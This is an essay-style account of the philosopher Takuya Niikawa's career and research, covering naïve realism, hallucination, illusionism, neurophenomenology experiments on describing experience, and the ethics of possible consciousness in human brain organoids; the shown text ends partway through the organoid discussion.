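# Takuya Niikawa: Career and Research of a Philosopher of Consciousness

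## Hokkaido University and the defence of naïve realism

Takuya Niikawa (新川拓哉) is a philosopher of mind at the Graduate School of Humanities at Kobe University in Japan. Niikawa works on perception, consciousness and introspection, which is people's capacity to attend to and report their own experiences.

This work is mainly about phenomenal consciousness, which is what it is like for someone to see, hurt or feel. Philosophers use "phenomenology" both for this felt character of experience and for the disciplined description of experience from the first person. Niikawa's papers on perception use the term for the felt character.

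Niikawa's 2021 essay *なぜ素朴実在論なのか？* (English title "Why am I a naïve realist?") uses the example of someone looking at a coffee cup. Naïve realists hold that, when the perception is genuine, the cup and its properties make up at least part of the experience's felt character. Their main rivals, the intentionalists (also called representationalists), hold that the way the experience represents the world fixes its felt character. Intentionalism can therefore allow exactly the same felt character with no cup in the room, and most of the difficulties with naïve realism arise because it cannot.

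### The route through Ōmori

Niikawa trained at Hokkaido University, where Tomoyuki Yamada supervised both the master's and the doctoral work. In a 2021 essay for a commemorative issue of the journal of the university's philosophical society, Niikawa looks back on how he came to hold naïve realism. The physicist Shōgo Tanimura had asked, in a text of more than a hundred pages, what point there is in building philosophical theories alongside scientific ones. Niikawa felt the question deserved an answer, and found on reflection that the published arguments for naïve realism did not fully capture the motive behind them.

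Niikawa's defence of naïve realism began with a doubt that the brain produces conscious experience. If it does, the cup that appears in a person's experience is a product of the brain. But that cup is the one the person reaches for and calls "this coffee cup", and light from it is supposed to trigger the brain activity. The cup would then be both cause and effect of the same neural events. One could reply that there are two cups, an outer one that causes the brain activity and an inner one that appears in experience. Niikawa objects that the outer cup, however similar, would then not be the one anyone talks about or picks up.

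The Japanese philosopher Shōzō Ōmori offered a solution. In Ōmori's monism of appearances, only experiences of something appearing fundamentally exist. A lamp is just its changing appearances, not an object that stays the same whether or not anyone looks, and the world is assembled from such scenes. Ōmori admitted that this sounds idealist and even solipsistic, and proposed to judge the view by whether it could accommodate science and common sense. Niikawa found it strongly persuasive, except in its treatment of other people.

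I can see another person wince, but their backache never appears in my experience. Ōmori dealt with this through a special mode of imagination (虚想, roughly "fictive imagining"). When I see one side of a cup, a whole cup seems to be there because I imagine the sides I would see from elsewhere. Likewise, a body seems to be a sad person because I imagine the sadness I would feel in that position. Niikawa objected that this explains why others *seem* conscious but leaves open whether they are. The difficulty does not arise in the same way for naïve realism. On this view, the cup that appears is an object in an independent world and has a back even when nobody sees it. The person who appears can likewise have experiences that nobody else can see.

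In the essay's English abstract, Niikawa describes the reason for defending naïve realism as existential and calls it a "craving for conscious peers". Wanting something to be true is not evidence that it is, and Niikawa does not offer the craving as evidence. It explains why someone would try to build a naïve realist picture of the world that is consistent with itself and with science. The craving counts against Ōmori's view, but an intentionalist may claim to accommodate conscious others just as well. Niikawa thinks that claim fails but discusses this only in a footnote, so the case against intentionalism has to come from the academic papers, beginning with the thesis.

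### The doctoral thesis

A Japan Society for the Promotion of Science (JSPS) fellowship for doctoral students supported the research in fiscal years 2012 and 2013, with a grant of ¥1.8 million under KAKENHI, Japan's main system of competitive public research grants. Niikawa was based in Britain for the first year. The *2012 Fiscal Year Annual Research Report* describes progress as slightly behind plan because discussing and writing philosophy in English took longer than expected. It already makes the central claim that a hallucinating person falsely judges that something like an apple is appearing, when nothing is appearing, not even an image.

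Hokkaido University awarded Niikawa a doctorate in letters on 25 March 2015 for *A Defence of Naïve Realism*. Yamada was the chief examiner, and Kei Chiba and Shigeru Taguchi were the other examiners.

The thesis has a positive part and a defensive part. In the positive part, Niikawa gives two arguments that only naïve realism captures the role that the felt character of perception plays for us. One concerns demonstrative thought, which picks out its object as "this" or "that". When people form the thought "this apple is red" and reflect on how they formed it, they find that the felt character of seeing the apple played an important part. Niikawa argues that first-person reflection is trustworthy for this process, without assuming that it is trustworthy in general. If the apple itself belongs to that felt character, it is easy to understand how the experience makes the apple available to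 think about. Drawing on the philosopher Thomas Raleigh, Niikawa argues that this role goes unexplained if the felt character consists of private qualities or of a representation.

The other argument is about reasons. People cite their experiences to support their judgements, as when someone says there is an apple here because they see it. Niikawa holds that we can introspect an experience only if it has a felt character. He argues that the reason an experience provides can guarantee the truth of the judgement only if that felt character could not have existed without the apple, and that naïve realism is the only one of the competing theories that implies this. He published a version of this argument in 2016 as *Naïve Realism and the Explanatory Role of Visual Phenomenology*.

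The defensive part deals with the argument from hallucination, which in outline runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a genuine perception of an apple has its felt character because the perceiver sees the apple and its visible properties.
2. The laws of nature allow a hallucination in someone who sees nothing whatever but whose inner state exactly matches the perceiver's. Introspection could not tell the two apart.
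3. Perception, illusion and hallucination all have the same kind of felt character.
4. Given 3, the reason introspection cannot separate the two cases must be that their felt character is the same.
5. Where the felt character is the same, whatever gives rise to it must be the same.
6. Seeing an apple cannot give rise to the felt character of the hallucination, since the hallucinator sees no apple. So it does not do so in the perception either, which contradicts 1.

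The standard response is disjunctivism, the view that perception and hallucination differ in kind even when the subject cannot tell them apart. The disjunctivists whom Niikawa opposes in the thesis accept that both have felt character, but reject step 5. Some of them say that a hallucination has its felt character simply by being indistinguishable from a perception. Niikawa replies that this explanation is backwards, and that the hallucination is indistinguishable because of its felt character.

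Others name some independent property P, for example that the visual system represents an apple. They run into the screening-off problem. The perceiver's inner state matches the hallucinator's, so the perceiver has P too, and if P is enough to explain the felt character of the hallucination, it is enough to explain that of the perception. Seeing the apple then adds nothing to the explanation. The intentionalist Adam Pautz had pointed out a gap in this argument, since a felt character could have two sufficient sources at once. Niikawa closes the gap with a further principle, that nobody can be aware of two independent things at the same time at the same place in the visual field. If P would make the perceiver aware of one thing and seeing would make the perceiver aware of another, they cannot both be sources of the felt character.

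Niikawa rejects the remaining step, step 3. In the thesis, he defends the eliminativist view that a hallucination has no visual felt character at all. He answers the objection that this is absurd by arguing that no good experiment could show whether people have a theory-neutral intuition to the contrary, and that no empirical evidence counts against the view.

Something must still happen in the mind of a person who hallucinates. William Fish, whose version of naïve realism Niikawa builds on, had defined hallucination by its effects on thought and behaviour. Niikawa objects that a person could hallucinate and die before any effects followed. Niikawa instead proposes in the thesis that the hallucinator has a "feeling of reality" with a content, such as *I am now seeing an apple*. The feeling is not visual, but it leads the subject to believe falsely that the experience has a visual felt character,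 and this belief keeps the subject from discovering the mistake. In ordinary perception the same feeling is fused with the visual felt character. Niikawa also points to the reverse case of patients who lose the feeling and to whom everything seems unreal.

Illusions need separate treatment because the subject does see something. A straight stick submerged in water really has the property of looking bent from a certain angle, and the stick and that property can together make up the felt character of the experience.

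The examiners called the project ambitious and approved it unanimously. They singled out its two-part account of introspection, on which people introspect hallucinations through the feeling of reality and perceptions through the visual felt character fused with that feeling. They judged that this account made it conceptually possible for naïve realism to address hallucination while keeping its advantages. They thought the revised screening-off argument was useful but not decisive, since disjunctivists might have further replies. Their main reservation was that a feeling of reality with representational content had no support from brain science and remained a hypothesis that later research might confirm or refute. They also wanted to know what a naïve realist should say about senses other than sight.

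### From no felt character to imagination

In the 2021 essay, Niikawa considers three objections to naïve realism and follows each through several replies and rejoinders. One objection is that a cup looks coloured, but on a common reading of the natural sciences, objects do not have colours of the sort we experience. Adapting an idea of Ōmori's, Niikawa replies that science describes the same cup without using colour words and does not imply that the cup has no colour. The rejoinder is that scientific predictions are far more precise and reliable than everyday ones, so we should conclude that what the scientific description omits does not exist.

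Another objection is that experience can change while the object stays the same, and these changes correspond most closely to changes in brain activity, which suggests that the brain produces the experience. The naïve realist can reply that the brain selects which properties of the object appear. But the brain handles information about objects, not the objects themselves, and it is unclear how it could select their properties.

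The remaining objection concerns hallucination. The essay replies that hallucination is a different kind of experience from perception and belongs with imagination. Critics answer that it is unnatural to put two experiences in different kinds when the subject cannot tell them apart.

Niikawa's final reply to all three objections is that the critic's conclusion may be natural, but we don't have to accept it. Niikawa concedes that this reply will persuade only someone who already has a strong reason to keep naïve realism, and the craving for conscious peers is meant to supply that reason. I find this concession candid, and I think it shows how defensive the position is on colour and the brain. Hallucination needs more discussion, because the claim that it belongs with imagination differs from the view in the thesis.

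The change began with *Naïve Realism and the Conception of Hallucination as Non-Sensory Phenomena* (Niikawa 2017), which criticises other eliminativists. Heather Logue had proposed that hallucinations represent a scene but have no felt character. Niikawa asks how someone hallucinating a pink elephant could then try to attend to it, since nothing in the visual field would show where to look. Jérôme Dokic and Jean-Rémy Martin had proposed the feeling of reality that the thesis adopted. Niikawa argues that this feeling is too unspecific to carry the detail of a visual scene, because it registers how well the visual system is working, not what the system is processing. Background beliefs cannot supply the missing detail, since a short-sighted person who firmly believes that the blur ahead is a sheep still sees a blur. The argument does not apply exactly to the thesis, which had given the feeling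 a content of its own, but if a feeling of reality cannot carry such detail, the thesis's account is in trouble too. Niikawa ends by suggesting that hallucinations might have the felt character of imagination.

In *Classification of Disjunctivism about the Phenomenology of Visual Experience* (2019), Niikawa proposed a new way to classify disjunctivist views. The usual division sorts disjunctivists by whether they describe the felt character of hallucination positively or only as indistinguishable from that of perception. Niikawa objected that this division leaves out eliminativists and that its positive class is too coarse to be informative.

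Niikawa (2023) gave the full account in *Naïve realism, imagination and hallucination*. Three KAKENHI grants supported the work (20K00001, 21K00011 and 22K19819), and it appeared in a numbered journal issue in 2026. It starts from Keith Allen's proposal that hallucinations are episodes of sensory imagination that the subject cannot control. This fits many real cases. People with migraine, for example, often hallucinate grids and patterns that move with their eyes, which is more like imagery than like seeing. The proposal has more difficulty explaining the "perfect" hallucination that philosophers discuss, in which the subject sees nothing but is in a brain state identical to a perceiver's.

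Niikawa extends Allen's view to that case by arguing that perception and visual imagination use the same neural machinery, down to the early visual areas. If this machinery is active but the result is not perception, Niikawa claims it is reasonable, though not necessarily the best option, to count the result as imagination. On this account, imagination represents properties. An imagined apple is usually vague in shade and shape, lacks texture, and comes without a feeling of presence. A perfect hallucination represents every property the perceiver would be aware of when seeing, so introspection cannot tell the two apart.

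Hallucination now has a felt character of its own, so the screening-off problem returns. Niikawa must explain why a perceiver in the same brain state does not also have the imaginative experience. Following Allen, Niikawa answers that the brain state yields a hallucination only if the subject is not seeing a matching scene. This condition could look ad hoc, so Niikawa supports it by arguing that it seems impossible to visualise an apple exactly where one is already seeing an identical apple. Niikawa reports trying many times and failing, and cites a similar remark by Wittgenstein.

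I think this is the weakest step in the argument. The evidence is one philosopher's introspection about deliberate imagining, whereas hallucination is involuntary. Niikawa assumes in a footnote that the same limit applies to hallucination.

The 2023 account in substance replaces the one in the thesis. Niikawa now writes that giving a perfect hallucination an imaginative felt character is much more intuitive than denying it any visual felt character, and attributes the rejected view to Fish and Logue without mentioning the thesis. The new position is also a form of positive disjunctivism, which the thesis had argued naïve realists could not adopt. Niikawa still denies that a perceiver could have two overlapping felt characters at once, and keeps the feeling of presence as one possible difference between seeing and ordinary imagining.

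### Disputes about definitions

If neither side can refute the other, they may be arguing about different things. Niikawa pursued this suspicion in two papers that first appeared in 2020.

The first, *Where is the Fundamental Disagreement Between Naive Realism and Intentionalism?* (Niikawa 2020), replies to Pautz. Pautz asks us to consider a genuine perception of a red, round tomato, an illusion in which a green, oval tomato looks red and round, and a hallucination of a red, round tomato. He then defines the felt character in question as the salient property that all three experiences share. On this definition, intentionalism looks simpler because it explains one property in one way. The naïve realist can oppose it only with the intuition that having this felt character just is seeing the redness and roundness of something, and this intuition is false of the hallucination.

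Niikawa answers that we need not define the property that way. We can define separate properties for genuine perception and hallucination, and leave open whether they have the same nature. The naïve intuition then applies only to genuine perception, so the hallucination cannot refute it. Niikawa adds that this intuition, unlike its rival, can come from introspection. Anyone can introspect while looking at a red, round tomato, but hardly anyone can hallucinate one at will to compare the experiences, so the belief that they feel the same must come from theory or imagination.

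Niikawa claims that the naïve intuition is irresistible. Even someone half persuaded by the argument from hallucination will have it again when they look at a tomato. This does not show that the intuition is true, and Niikawa does not claim that introspection is reliable. On Niikawa's diagnosis, naïve realists are trying to describe a coherent world in which the intuition is true, while intentionalists want the simplest unified theory of all three cases. Which project is worth pursuing depends on the aims of philosophy. Both theories might even be correct about different aspects of the same experience.

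This fits well with the motive Niikawa admitted to a year later, but less well with the 2023 paper. In 2020 Niikawa suggested that the naïve realist project may not need a positive account of how hallucination feels. In the 2023 paper, lacking a good account of hallucination counts as a significant theoretical disadvantage. The later standard seems better to me, since a picture of the world that doesn't account for hallucination is not yet coherent.

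The second paper applies the same method to illusionism, the view that phenomenal consciousness does not exist. Many philosophers find this ridiculous, and Niikawa (2021), in *Illusionism and definitions of phenomenal consciousness*, asks how competent people can disagree so radically. Niikawa collects six ways of explaining what "phenomenal consciousness" means:

- the phrase "what it is like";
- pointing inwardly at one's own experience;
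- thought experiments, such as the philosophical zombie, a physical duplicate of a person with no experience;
- scientific knowledge about secondary properties, of which colour is the usual example;
- theoretical properties, such as being ineffable or intrinsic;
- the idea that with experience there is no gap between how things appear and how they are.

For each explanation, Niikawa asks whether one can reasonably doubt that what it describes exists. Doubt is reasonable in the sense given by some explanations, unreasonable in the sense given by others, and controversial in the rest. Niikawa finds no single sense in which illusionists and their opponents disagree about whether doubt is reasonable, and concludes that their dispute is fundamentally terminological.

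Some illusionists would not accept this reconciliation. *Defining consciousness and denying its existence. Sailing between Charybdis and Scylla* (2025) defends accepting the innocent-sounding definition that realists prefer while still denying that phenomenal consciousness exists. If that can be done, the two sides do contradict each other about the same thing, and Niikawa's diagnosis fails at least for these illusionists.

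Niikawa also wrote two shorter pieces on perception. In *Naïve Realism and Phenomenal Intentionality* (2020), according to its PhilArchive abstract, he argues that a naïve realist can also hold that perception is about things in virtue of its felt character, and that adopting naïve realism helps defenders of this second view answer two objections. A 2022 commentary with Yasushi Ogusa, listed on PhilPeople, responds to Declan Smithies's thesis that the felt character of a perceptual experience is enough on its own to give some justification for belief. Niikawa and Ogusa reply that perceptual justification seems to require two kinds of knowledge as well. This limits the role of felt character, on which Niikawa's doctoral thesis had relied heavily.

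## Postdoctoral years and experiments with neuroscientists

Niikawa's papers on perception rely heavily on what people notice when they reflect on their own experience. While writing many of these papers, Niikawa also ran experiments on whether untrained people can describe their experience well enough for scientists to use their descriptions.

Niikawa was a JSPS postdoctoral fellow at Chiba University in 2016 and 2017, a collaborating researcher at Hokkaido University in 2018 and 2019, and a lecturer at Kobe University from 2020. These dates come mainly from grant records. KAKEN's *Niikawa Takuya*, a page in the public database of KAKENHI grants, lists posts from fiscal year 2016 onwards.

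The dates of two posts abroad are uncertain. An undated author note, Argumenta's *Takuya Niikawa*, describes Niikawa as a visiting researcher at the University of Glasgow while a fellow at Chiba, so the visit was probably between 2016 and early 2018. Two articles from October 2020 list both Hokkaido and the Institut Jean Nicod, part of the École normale supérieure in Paris, in their bylines. The grant record lists Niikawa at Kobe in that fiscal year, so the Paris post was probably earlier.

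### The problem with reports

The collaboration began at Chiba with a KAKENHI-funded philosophical study of the methods of consciousness science, which Niikawa led in fiscal years 2016 and 2017. The other members were the philosopher Katsunori Miyahara, Satoshi Nishida of Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), and Hiro Taiyo Hamada, a researcher at the Tokyo company Araya and the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology. In May 2017 the four gave a talk in Osaka called "How can we collaborate to study dynamic consciousness?"

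In many experiments on consciousness, participants press a button to report what they see, such as a face or a house. These reports are easy to analyse, but they leave out how the face or house looked, how the experience changed and what the participant was attending to. A spoken description could include all of this, but untrained people often describe something other than their experience. When asked about the experience of seeing a branch, they describe the branch itself, remember other branches or offer a theory about how people see branches.

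In 1996, the biologist Francisco Varela proposed neurophenomenology as a way to combine brain measurements with phenomenology, the disciplined first-person description of experience. Varela thought that good description took long training, so some researchers work with experienced meditators. Others use skilled interviewers, who also need training. Questionnaires are easier to use, but it is hard to write good questions about an experience that nobody has yet described well. In *Developing a Short-term Phenomenological Training Program*, Miyahara, Niikawa and colleagues (2020) sought to develop training that a newcomer could complete in one visit to the laboratory.

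### Teaching people to describe what they see

A plate looks different as someone walks around it, although the plate itself does not change. The training was meant to teach people to describe how a thing looks to them and what they are doing as they look, such as focusing on one part or taking in the whole. It used ambiguous figures because they make the difference between a thing and its appearance obvious. One was the Necker cube, a line drawing that seems to flip between two cubes facing different ways. Another can look like either a witch or a man.

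Thirteen people took part in the first experiment, ten of whom received the training. All of them described seeing a drawing of a smiling face, a branch and a glass. They did this before the training, between its two stages and at the end. In the first stage, the trainees spent up to fifteen minutes describing each ambiguous figure. In the second, a trainer commented on their descriptions and asked questions to help improve them. For the cube, the trainer might ask how many cubes they saw, whether they could switch between them at will, and what they did to switch. The three people in the control group described similar figures that do not flip, and the trainer only repeated their descriptions back to them.

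One participant first said that the branch had different colours, as if it had a front and a back, and that it thinned towards a Y-shaped tip. After both stages, they said that the near end seemed to stretch towards them when they focused on it, and that this feeling weakened when they looked at the thicker end. Eight of the ten trained participants improved in some way. Five improved with both the drawing and the solid objects, two with the drawing only, and one after the first stage but not in the final test. Nobody in the control group improved.

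The second stage was harder to run, because the trainer had to respond on the spot to unpredictable descriptions. Seven participants had already improved after the first stage, so the group tried that stage alone on 18 new people, using only pictures. Only five improved. Two others had been good at the task from the start, and the remaining eleven described their experience poorly both before and after. One picture, which the researchers called the "cracked egg", was a circle with a wavy line across it. One participant responded to it by talking about liking soft-boiled eggs. After the training, the same participant said that the picture was starting to look like takoyaki, a ball-shaped snack, and attributed this to a life spent in Osaka.

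Miyahara and colleagues could not explain why the first stage did so much worse the second time, and they warn that the samples were small. The first experiment also calls for caution because the researchers judged improvement from the content of the descriptions, yet in the later tests they had told participants to give priority to things they had not yet mentioned. That instruction could produce new kinds of remark without any gain in skill, and the three untrained controls were too few to show whether it did. The second experiment had no control group.

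In 2018 the group gave a talk on this work with the subtitle "Lessons from a failed attempt", though in the published article they call the results mixed. The attempt to find an inexpensive method did fail, because the version that helped most participants needed a skilled trainer, and the version that any laboratory could run helped about a quarter of them. The group suggests filming an experienced describer at work, so that participants can see what a good description is like without a trainer present. They also recommend warning participants in advance about common mistakes, such as reporting associations.

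### Comparing two experiences

Untrained people may also describe an experience better if they can compare it with a similar one. For example, it is easier to say what Vegemite tastes like after trying miso. Niikawa, Miyahara and colleagues use this analogy to explain their contrast-based method in *A new experimental phenomenological method to explore the subjective features of psychological phenomena* (2020). They tested the method on binocular rivalry, in which each eye sees a different image and people see the two images alternate instead of a stable mixture.

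Twenty people aged 20 to 28 looked at a screen through a device with mirrors. In the rivalry display, one eye saw stripes slanting to the left and the other saw stripes slanting to the right. The stripes seemed to change even though the display stayed the same. The researchers also showed both eyes an animation that imitated rivalry by actually changing the stripes, with its timing taken from a computer model of rivalry.

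Participants first looked at ten displays and said whether the figure in each was really changing or only seemed to be. The researchers did not explain what rivalry was, so that participants would not simply report what they expected to see. The task was fairly hard, with answers taking about 13 seconds on average and 11 of the 20 participants needing more than one round. The researchers excluded two people who could not tell the displays apart.

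In the interview that followed, the participant could ask to see either display at any time and explained how they told the two apart. The interviewer then asked for clarification without suggesting an answer. If the participant called the figure wobbly, for example, the interviewer asked what they meant. The interviewer also asked how the figures looked, how the participant was looking at them and how it felt. Finally, the participant filled in a questionnaire from memory, rating both displays on 22 statements such as "It was unclear when the transformation of the figure started and ended."

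The researchers had formed eight hypotheses, mostly from their own experience of rivalry. They counted a hypothesis as supported by the interviews if more than six of the 18 remaining participants said something that fitted it and nobody contradicted it. They admit this threshold was arbitrary. The questionnaire supported a hypothesis if the ratings for the two displays differed significantly.

| Hypothesis about rivalry | Interviews: for / against | Supported by questionnaire |
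|---|---|---|
| It is unclear when a change starts and ends | 8 / 0 | Yes |
| It is unclear where and in what shape a change happens | 9 / 0 | Yes |
| The figure looks indistinct at any one moment | 9 / 2 | No |
| The figure is unstable, with small irregular changes | 7 / 2 | Yes |
| The two figures do not always lie on one plane | 8 / 0 | Yes |
| Changes depend on the viewer, for example on attention or blinking | 12 / 0 | Yes |
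| The distance to the figure is ambiguous | 0 / 0 | No |
| It is hard to keep looking at one point | 7 / 1 | No |

Earlier research had established that attention and eye movements affect rivalry. Niikawa and colleagues found the same and take this as strong evidence that their method is valid, though matching one well-known effect is a modest test. Their more original result concerns the switch from one image to the other. Earlier researchers had described a wave spreading across the figure, and Niikawa and colleagues add that the wave has no clear beginning or end in time or space. One participant said of the rivalry display, "I find myself already seeing something different."

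Several people saw the two sets of stripes at different depths, yet nobody in the interviews said that the distance to the figure was unclear. The researchers leave this puzzle for further work and suggest that noticing ambiguous depth may take some expertise.

One worry is that the four researchers who proposed the hypotheses also coded the interviews. A bigger one is that the study compares rivalry with only one animation. The researchers accept that another animation might have drawn attention to other features, but reply that this would not make their descriptions wrong, just as comparing Vegemite with a different food would not make an earlier description of Vegemite wrong. This reply works well for direct descriptions of rivalry, but less well for comparisons with the animation. One participant said that the borders between changing sections were very clear in the animation. The researchers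 counted this as evidence that the borders were unclear in rivalry, but it may show only that they were clear in the animation.

Researchers elsewhere have since taken up a similar problem. In *The complexity of human subjective experience during binocular rivalry*, Yilmaz, Pabel and colleagues (2025) object that yes-or-no answers and rating scales reduce a rich experience to a few categories fixed in advance.

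A KAKENHI grant on the structure of consciousness supported both of the group's 2020 studies. The grant was worth ¥4.29 million, according to KAKEN's *Neurophenomenology on the Structures of Consciousness*, and Niikawa led the project from April 2018 to March 2021. In the final report, *Neurophenomenology on the Structures of Consciousness*, Niikawa (2021) writes that the group had also run an experiment on what happens in the brain when people reflect on their experience in this way. The group was still analysing the data in 2021, and its members gave talks on the subject at three conferences in 2023.

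### Sorting questions and theories

Alongside the experiments, Niikawa worked on a more basic difficulty, which is that theories of consciousness often seem to compete when they may be answering different questions. Niikawa (2020), in *A Map of Consciousness Studies*, sorts the questions into five categories:

- **Definitional:** what the word "consciousness" means.
- **Phenomenological:** what experience is like. This covers its changing contents, such as colours and tastes, its basic kinds, such as perception and emotion, and its constant structures, such as unity.
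- **Epistemological:** how people know about their own consciousness and that of others.
- **Ontological:** how consciousness is related to the physical world, and which things have it.
- **Axiological:** what consciousness is worth, whether for thinking, for knowledge, morally or aesthetically.

The article also lists the methods researchers use to try to answer each question and the weaknesses of each method. Introspection, for instance, works well for the sweetness or smokiness of a whisky but cannot settle whether people literally see one event cause another. Researchers can also infer what consciousness is from a claim about what it does. One such inference resembles the argument about demonstrative thought in Niikawa's doctoral thesis. Niikawa writes that the difficulty with all such inferences is justifying the starting claim.

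Niikawa applies the map to two leading theories. Supporters of integrated information theory define consciousness by five features that they consider self-evident, and then identify it with a certain structure of information in a physical system. Niikawa objects that several philosophers doubt the five features. He adds that the identity does not follow from experiments, which may show that the structure and consciousness occur together, but they would also do so if one caused the other.

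Global workspace theorists hold that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available. Stanislas Dehaene, a leading advocate, defines consciousness partly by whether people can report what they are aware of. Niikawa argues that because the two theories start from different definitions, researchers should first check whether both theories are about the same thing. He took the same approach to illusionism that year.

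Niikawa, Miyahara and colleagues (2022), in *Functions of consciousness*, offer a similar framework for theories of what consciousness does. It has three dimensions.

The first is the target of the theory. Some theories concern conscious creatures, such as people or bats, and what they can do because they are conscious. Others concern conscious mental states, such as seeing a face, and the role these states play in the creature's mind. A theory may also cover only one kind of experience, such as pain, or what all experiences have in common.

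To explain why consciousness evolved, researchers need to show that it explains some useful ability, but to find out how a brain comes to be conscious, they need a function that explains consciousness, so that they can look for the mechanism that performs it. The same function cannot both explain and be explained by the same kind of consciousness without circularity.

The last dimension is whether the function is necessary for consciousness, sufficient for it, or both. Some answers are surely true but useless, such as that a creature must process information to be conscious, or that being able to do everything the philosopher David Chalmers can do is sufficient. A good account should therefore include as much as possible in what is necessary and as little as possible in what is sufficient.

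Dehaene's theory shows how the framework works. He writes that consciousness may summarise the current scene and pass the summary to the brain areas responsible for memory, decision and action. This describes the role of a mental state, so the target is conscious states. The order of explanation is less clear. In one chapter of his book, Dehaene discusses what consciousness is good for, which suggests that consciousness explains an ability. Elsewhere, he says that information must set off activity in the global workspace to become conscious, which suggests that the function explains consciousness. He also says that consciousness simply is the global sharing of information.

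Niikawa and colleagues suggest that this could be consistent if a mental state becomes conscious because of the role it plays, while a creature gains new abilities because it is conscious. Dehaene would then have to explain how conscious states are related to conscious creatures. His statements also differ on the third dimension. If information must set off activity in the workspace, that activity is necessary for consciousness, but if consciousness just is global sharing, then global sharing is also sufficient.

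The framework cannot show whether Dehaene is right. It is most useful for finding theories that only seem to conflict, and is less useful to someone who thinks every kind of consciousness is identical to its function. The group responds to that view mainly by citing existing objections.

### From descriptions to data

The group continued to work together under a series of KAKENHI grants, which KAKEN lists by fiscal year:

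| Years | Subject | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | Methods of consciousness science | Niikawa |
| 2018–2020 | Structure of consciousness | Niikawa |
| 2020–2022 | Habit in the philosophy and science of mind | Miyahara |
| 2021–2024 | How far introspection gives knowledge | Niikawa |
| 2022–2023 | Cognitive effects of online information that lacks a sense of reality | Nishida |
| 2023–2025 | Enactive theory, which understands the mind through a living being's activity | Miyahara |
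| 2024–2026 | Narrative Consciousness Studies | Nishida |

Niikawa was a member of the projects that Miyahara and Nishida led. The grants on habit and introspection supported the 2022 framework, and the habit grant also contributed to the map.

Narrative Consciousness Studies returns to the problem of button presses and unreliable descriptions. NICT's *Revolutionizing Consciousness Research* describes how three groups divide the work. Niikawa's group develops ways to collect rich and reliable descriptions from people without special training, and has its own KAKENHI grant at Kobe for the same three years. Hitomi Yanaka's group uses AI-based text analysis to turn the meaning of these descriptions into numbers. Nishida's group then looks for correlations between the numbers and brain activity. According to Japan's education ministry, the reason for turning descriptions into numbers is that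 scientists cannot easily use descriptions in quantitative research (MEXT, 2024).

Yanaka had already worked with the four researchers on a 2023 conference paper about using computers to analyse descriptions of experience. The grant on online information supported that paper. NICT presents the three-part programme as a set of goals and does not report findings. Any correlations found would not show whether brain activity causes an experience or is identical to it, a limit that Niikawa pointed out in 2020.

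The programme also depends on the quality of the descriptions. If a participant talks about takoyaki instead of describing what they see, the text analysis will measure the meaning of that remark, and Nishida's group will compare brain activity with the result. Niikawa's group therefore has to solve the problem that made the cheap version of the training programme fail.

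## Kobe University and the ethics of organoids and artificial subjects

After becoming a lecturer at Kobe in 2020, Niikawa turned to possible conscious subjects that, unlike the participants in the earlier experiments on describing experience, cannot report anything. By March 2021, Niikawa was publishing with Tsutomu Sawai, a bioethicist then at Kyoto University, on human brain organoids, which are three-dimensional neural tissue grown in the laboratory from human stem cells.

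A Japanese group first made such tissue in 2008, and scientists use it to study brain development and disease and to look for drugs. In a Japanese paper of March 2021, Niikawa, Sawai and the organoid researcher Hideya Sakaguchi describe organoids as pea-sized at most, with no blood vessels, sense organs or body, though their cells fire in fairly complex patterns. The paper opens with Hilary Putnam's "brain in a vat", a thought experiment about a brain kept alive in nutrients while a computer makes everything seem normal to it. Philosophers had used it to ask how anyone can know that they are not such a brain, but they had not seriously asked whether it would be right to keep one, probably because they thought doing so was impossible.

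### The precautionary argument

Niikawa, Hayashi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Brain Organoids and Consciousness*, set out the full argument in English, with support from KAKENHI and the Japan Agency for Medical Research and Development. In outline it runs as follows:

1. How people ought to treat organoids depends to a large extent on whether organoids are conscious.
2. No accepted test shows whether they are.
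3. Suppose theorists disagree about whether something is conscious, and treating it as unconscious would do it more harm than good. People should then assume that it is conscious.
4. Organoids meet both conditions, so people should assume that organoids are conscious.
5. How much moral consideration a conscious being deserves depends mainly on what kinds of experience it can have.
6. Researchers should therefore ask what kinds of experience an organoid could have, and limit their experiments accordingly.

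We usually find out whether someone is conscious by asking them or looking for purposeful behaviour. An organoid cannot speak or move, so its lack of response is little evidence that it isn't conscious. Theories of consciousness give conflicting answers. Panpsychists hold that even the smallest physical things are conscious, and integrated information theory probably implies that existing organoids have some consciousness too. Enactivists hold that consciousness requires a body that interacts skilfully with its surroundings, which excludes any organoid in a dish, however developed. On representational theories, the answer depends on the stage of development. An organoid might first become able to represent what happens outside it, and only later its own representations. Some of these theories require only the first ability for consciousness, while others require both.

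Step 3 is the precautionary principle, which counts only harms and benefits to the organoid. Treating the organoid as mere material may harm it if it is conscious, whereas treating it as conscious does it no harm if it is not. Niikawa and colleagues take account of every theory that academics seriously discuss, so panpsychism and integrated information theory are enough to create the disagreement the principle requires.

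Researchers cannot yet work out what to do from this assumption alone. A being that can have pleasant or unpleasant experiences matters for its own sake, but philosophers disagree about whether the same is true of a being whose experiences are too primitive to feel good or bad. An organoid might be a being of this second kind, so the authors ask whether organoids could have pleasant or unpleasant experiences.

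Nobody knows what an organoid experiences either, but the authors argue that this is easier to study if researchers assume that the organoid is conscious. The deepest mystery, they say, is what makes something conscious, and this assumption lets researchers set it aside. Researchers can then use what scientists have learned about how people's experience varies with stimuli, bodily states, brain areas and cognitive functions. The authors compare this to a box that smells of vanilla. The smell alone is poor evidence of vanilla ice cream, because the box might contain biscuits or perfume. But if we already know that the box contains ice cream, the smell is good evidence that the ice cream is vanilla.

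The analogy works only if organoids are enough like human brains. We know how vanilla ice cream smells because people have opened many such boxes, but nobody has done the equivalent with an organoid. Niikawa and his co-authors suggest that an organoid built like the visual cortex might experience a flash of light followed by darkness. A critic may doubt that the visual cortex can produce visual experience without the rest of the brain. They answer that if the tissue is conscious at all, visual experience is the most plausible kind. But if the reason for thinking it conscious is panpsychism, on which consciousness does not require a brain, findings about human brains may be a poor guide to what it experiences. Niikawa and his co-authors call these inferences highly speculative.

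### From glucose to laboratory rules

In people, for example, the brain's use of glucose varies with the level of consciousness. An organoid's use of glucose also varies, partly with how researchers culture it. If different levels of consciousness feel different, perhaps lively or drowsy, a conscious organoid might have such feelings too. If a very low level of consciousness feels bad, researchers ought to keep the organoid's glucose metabolism high enough to prevent that feeling.

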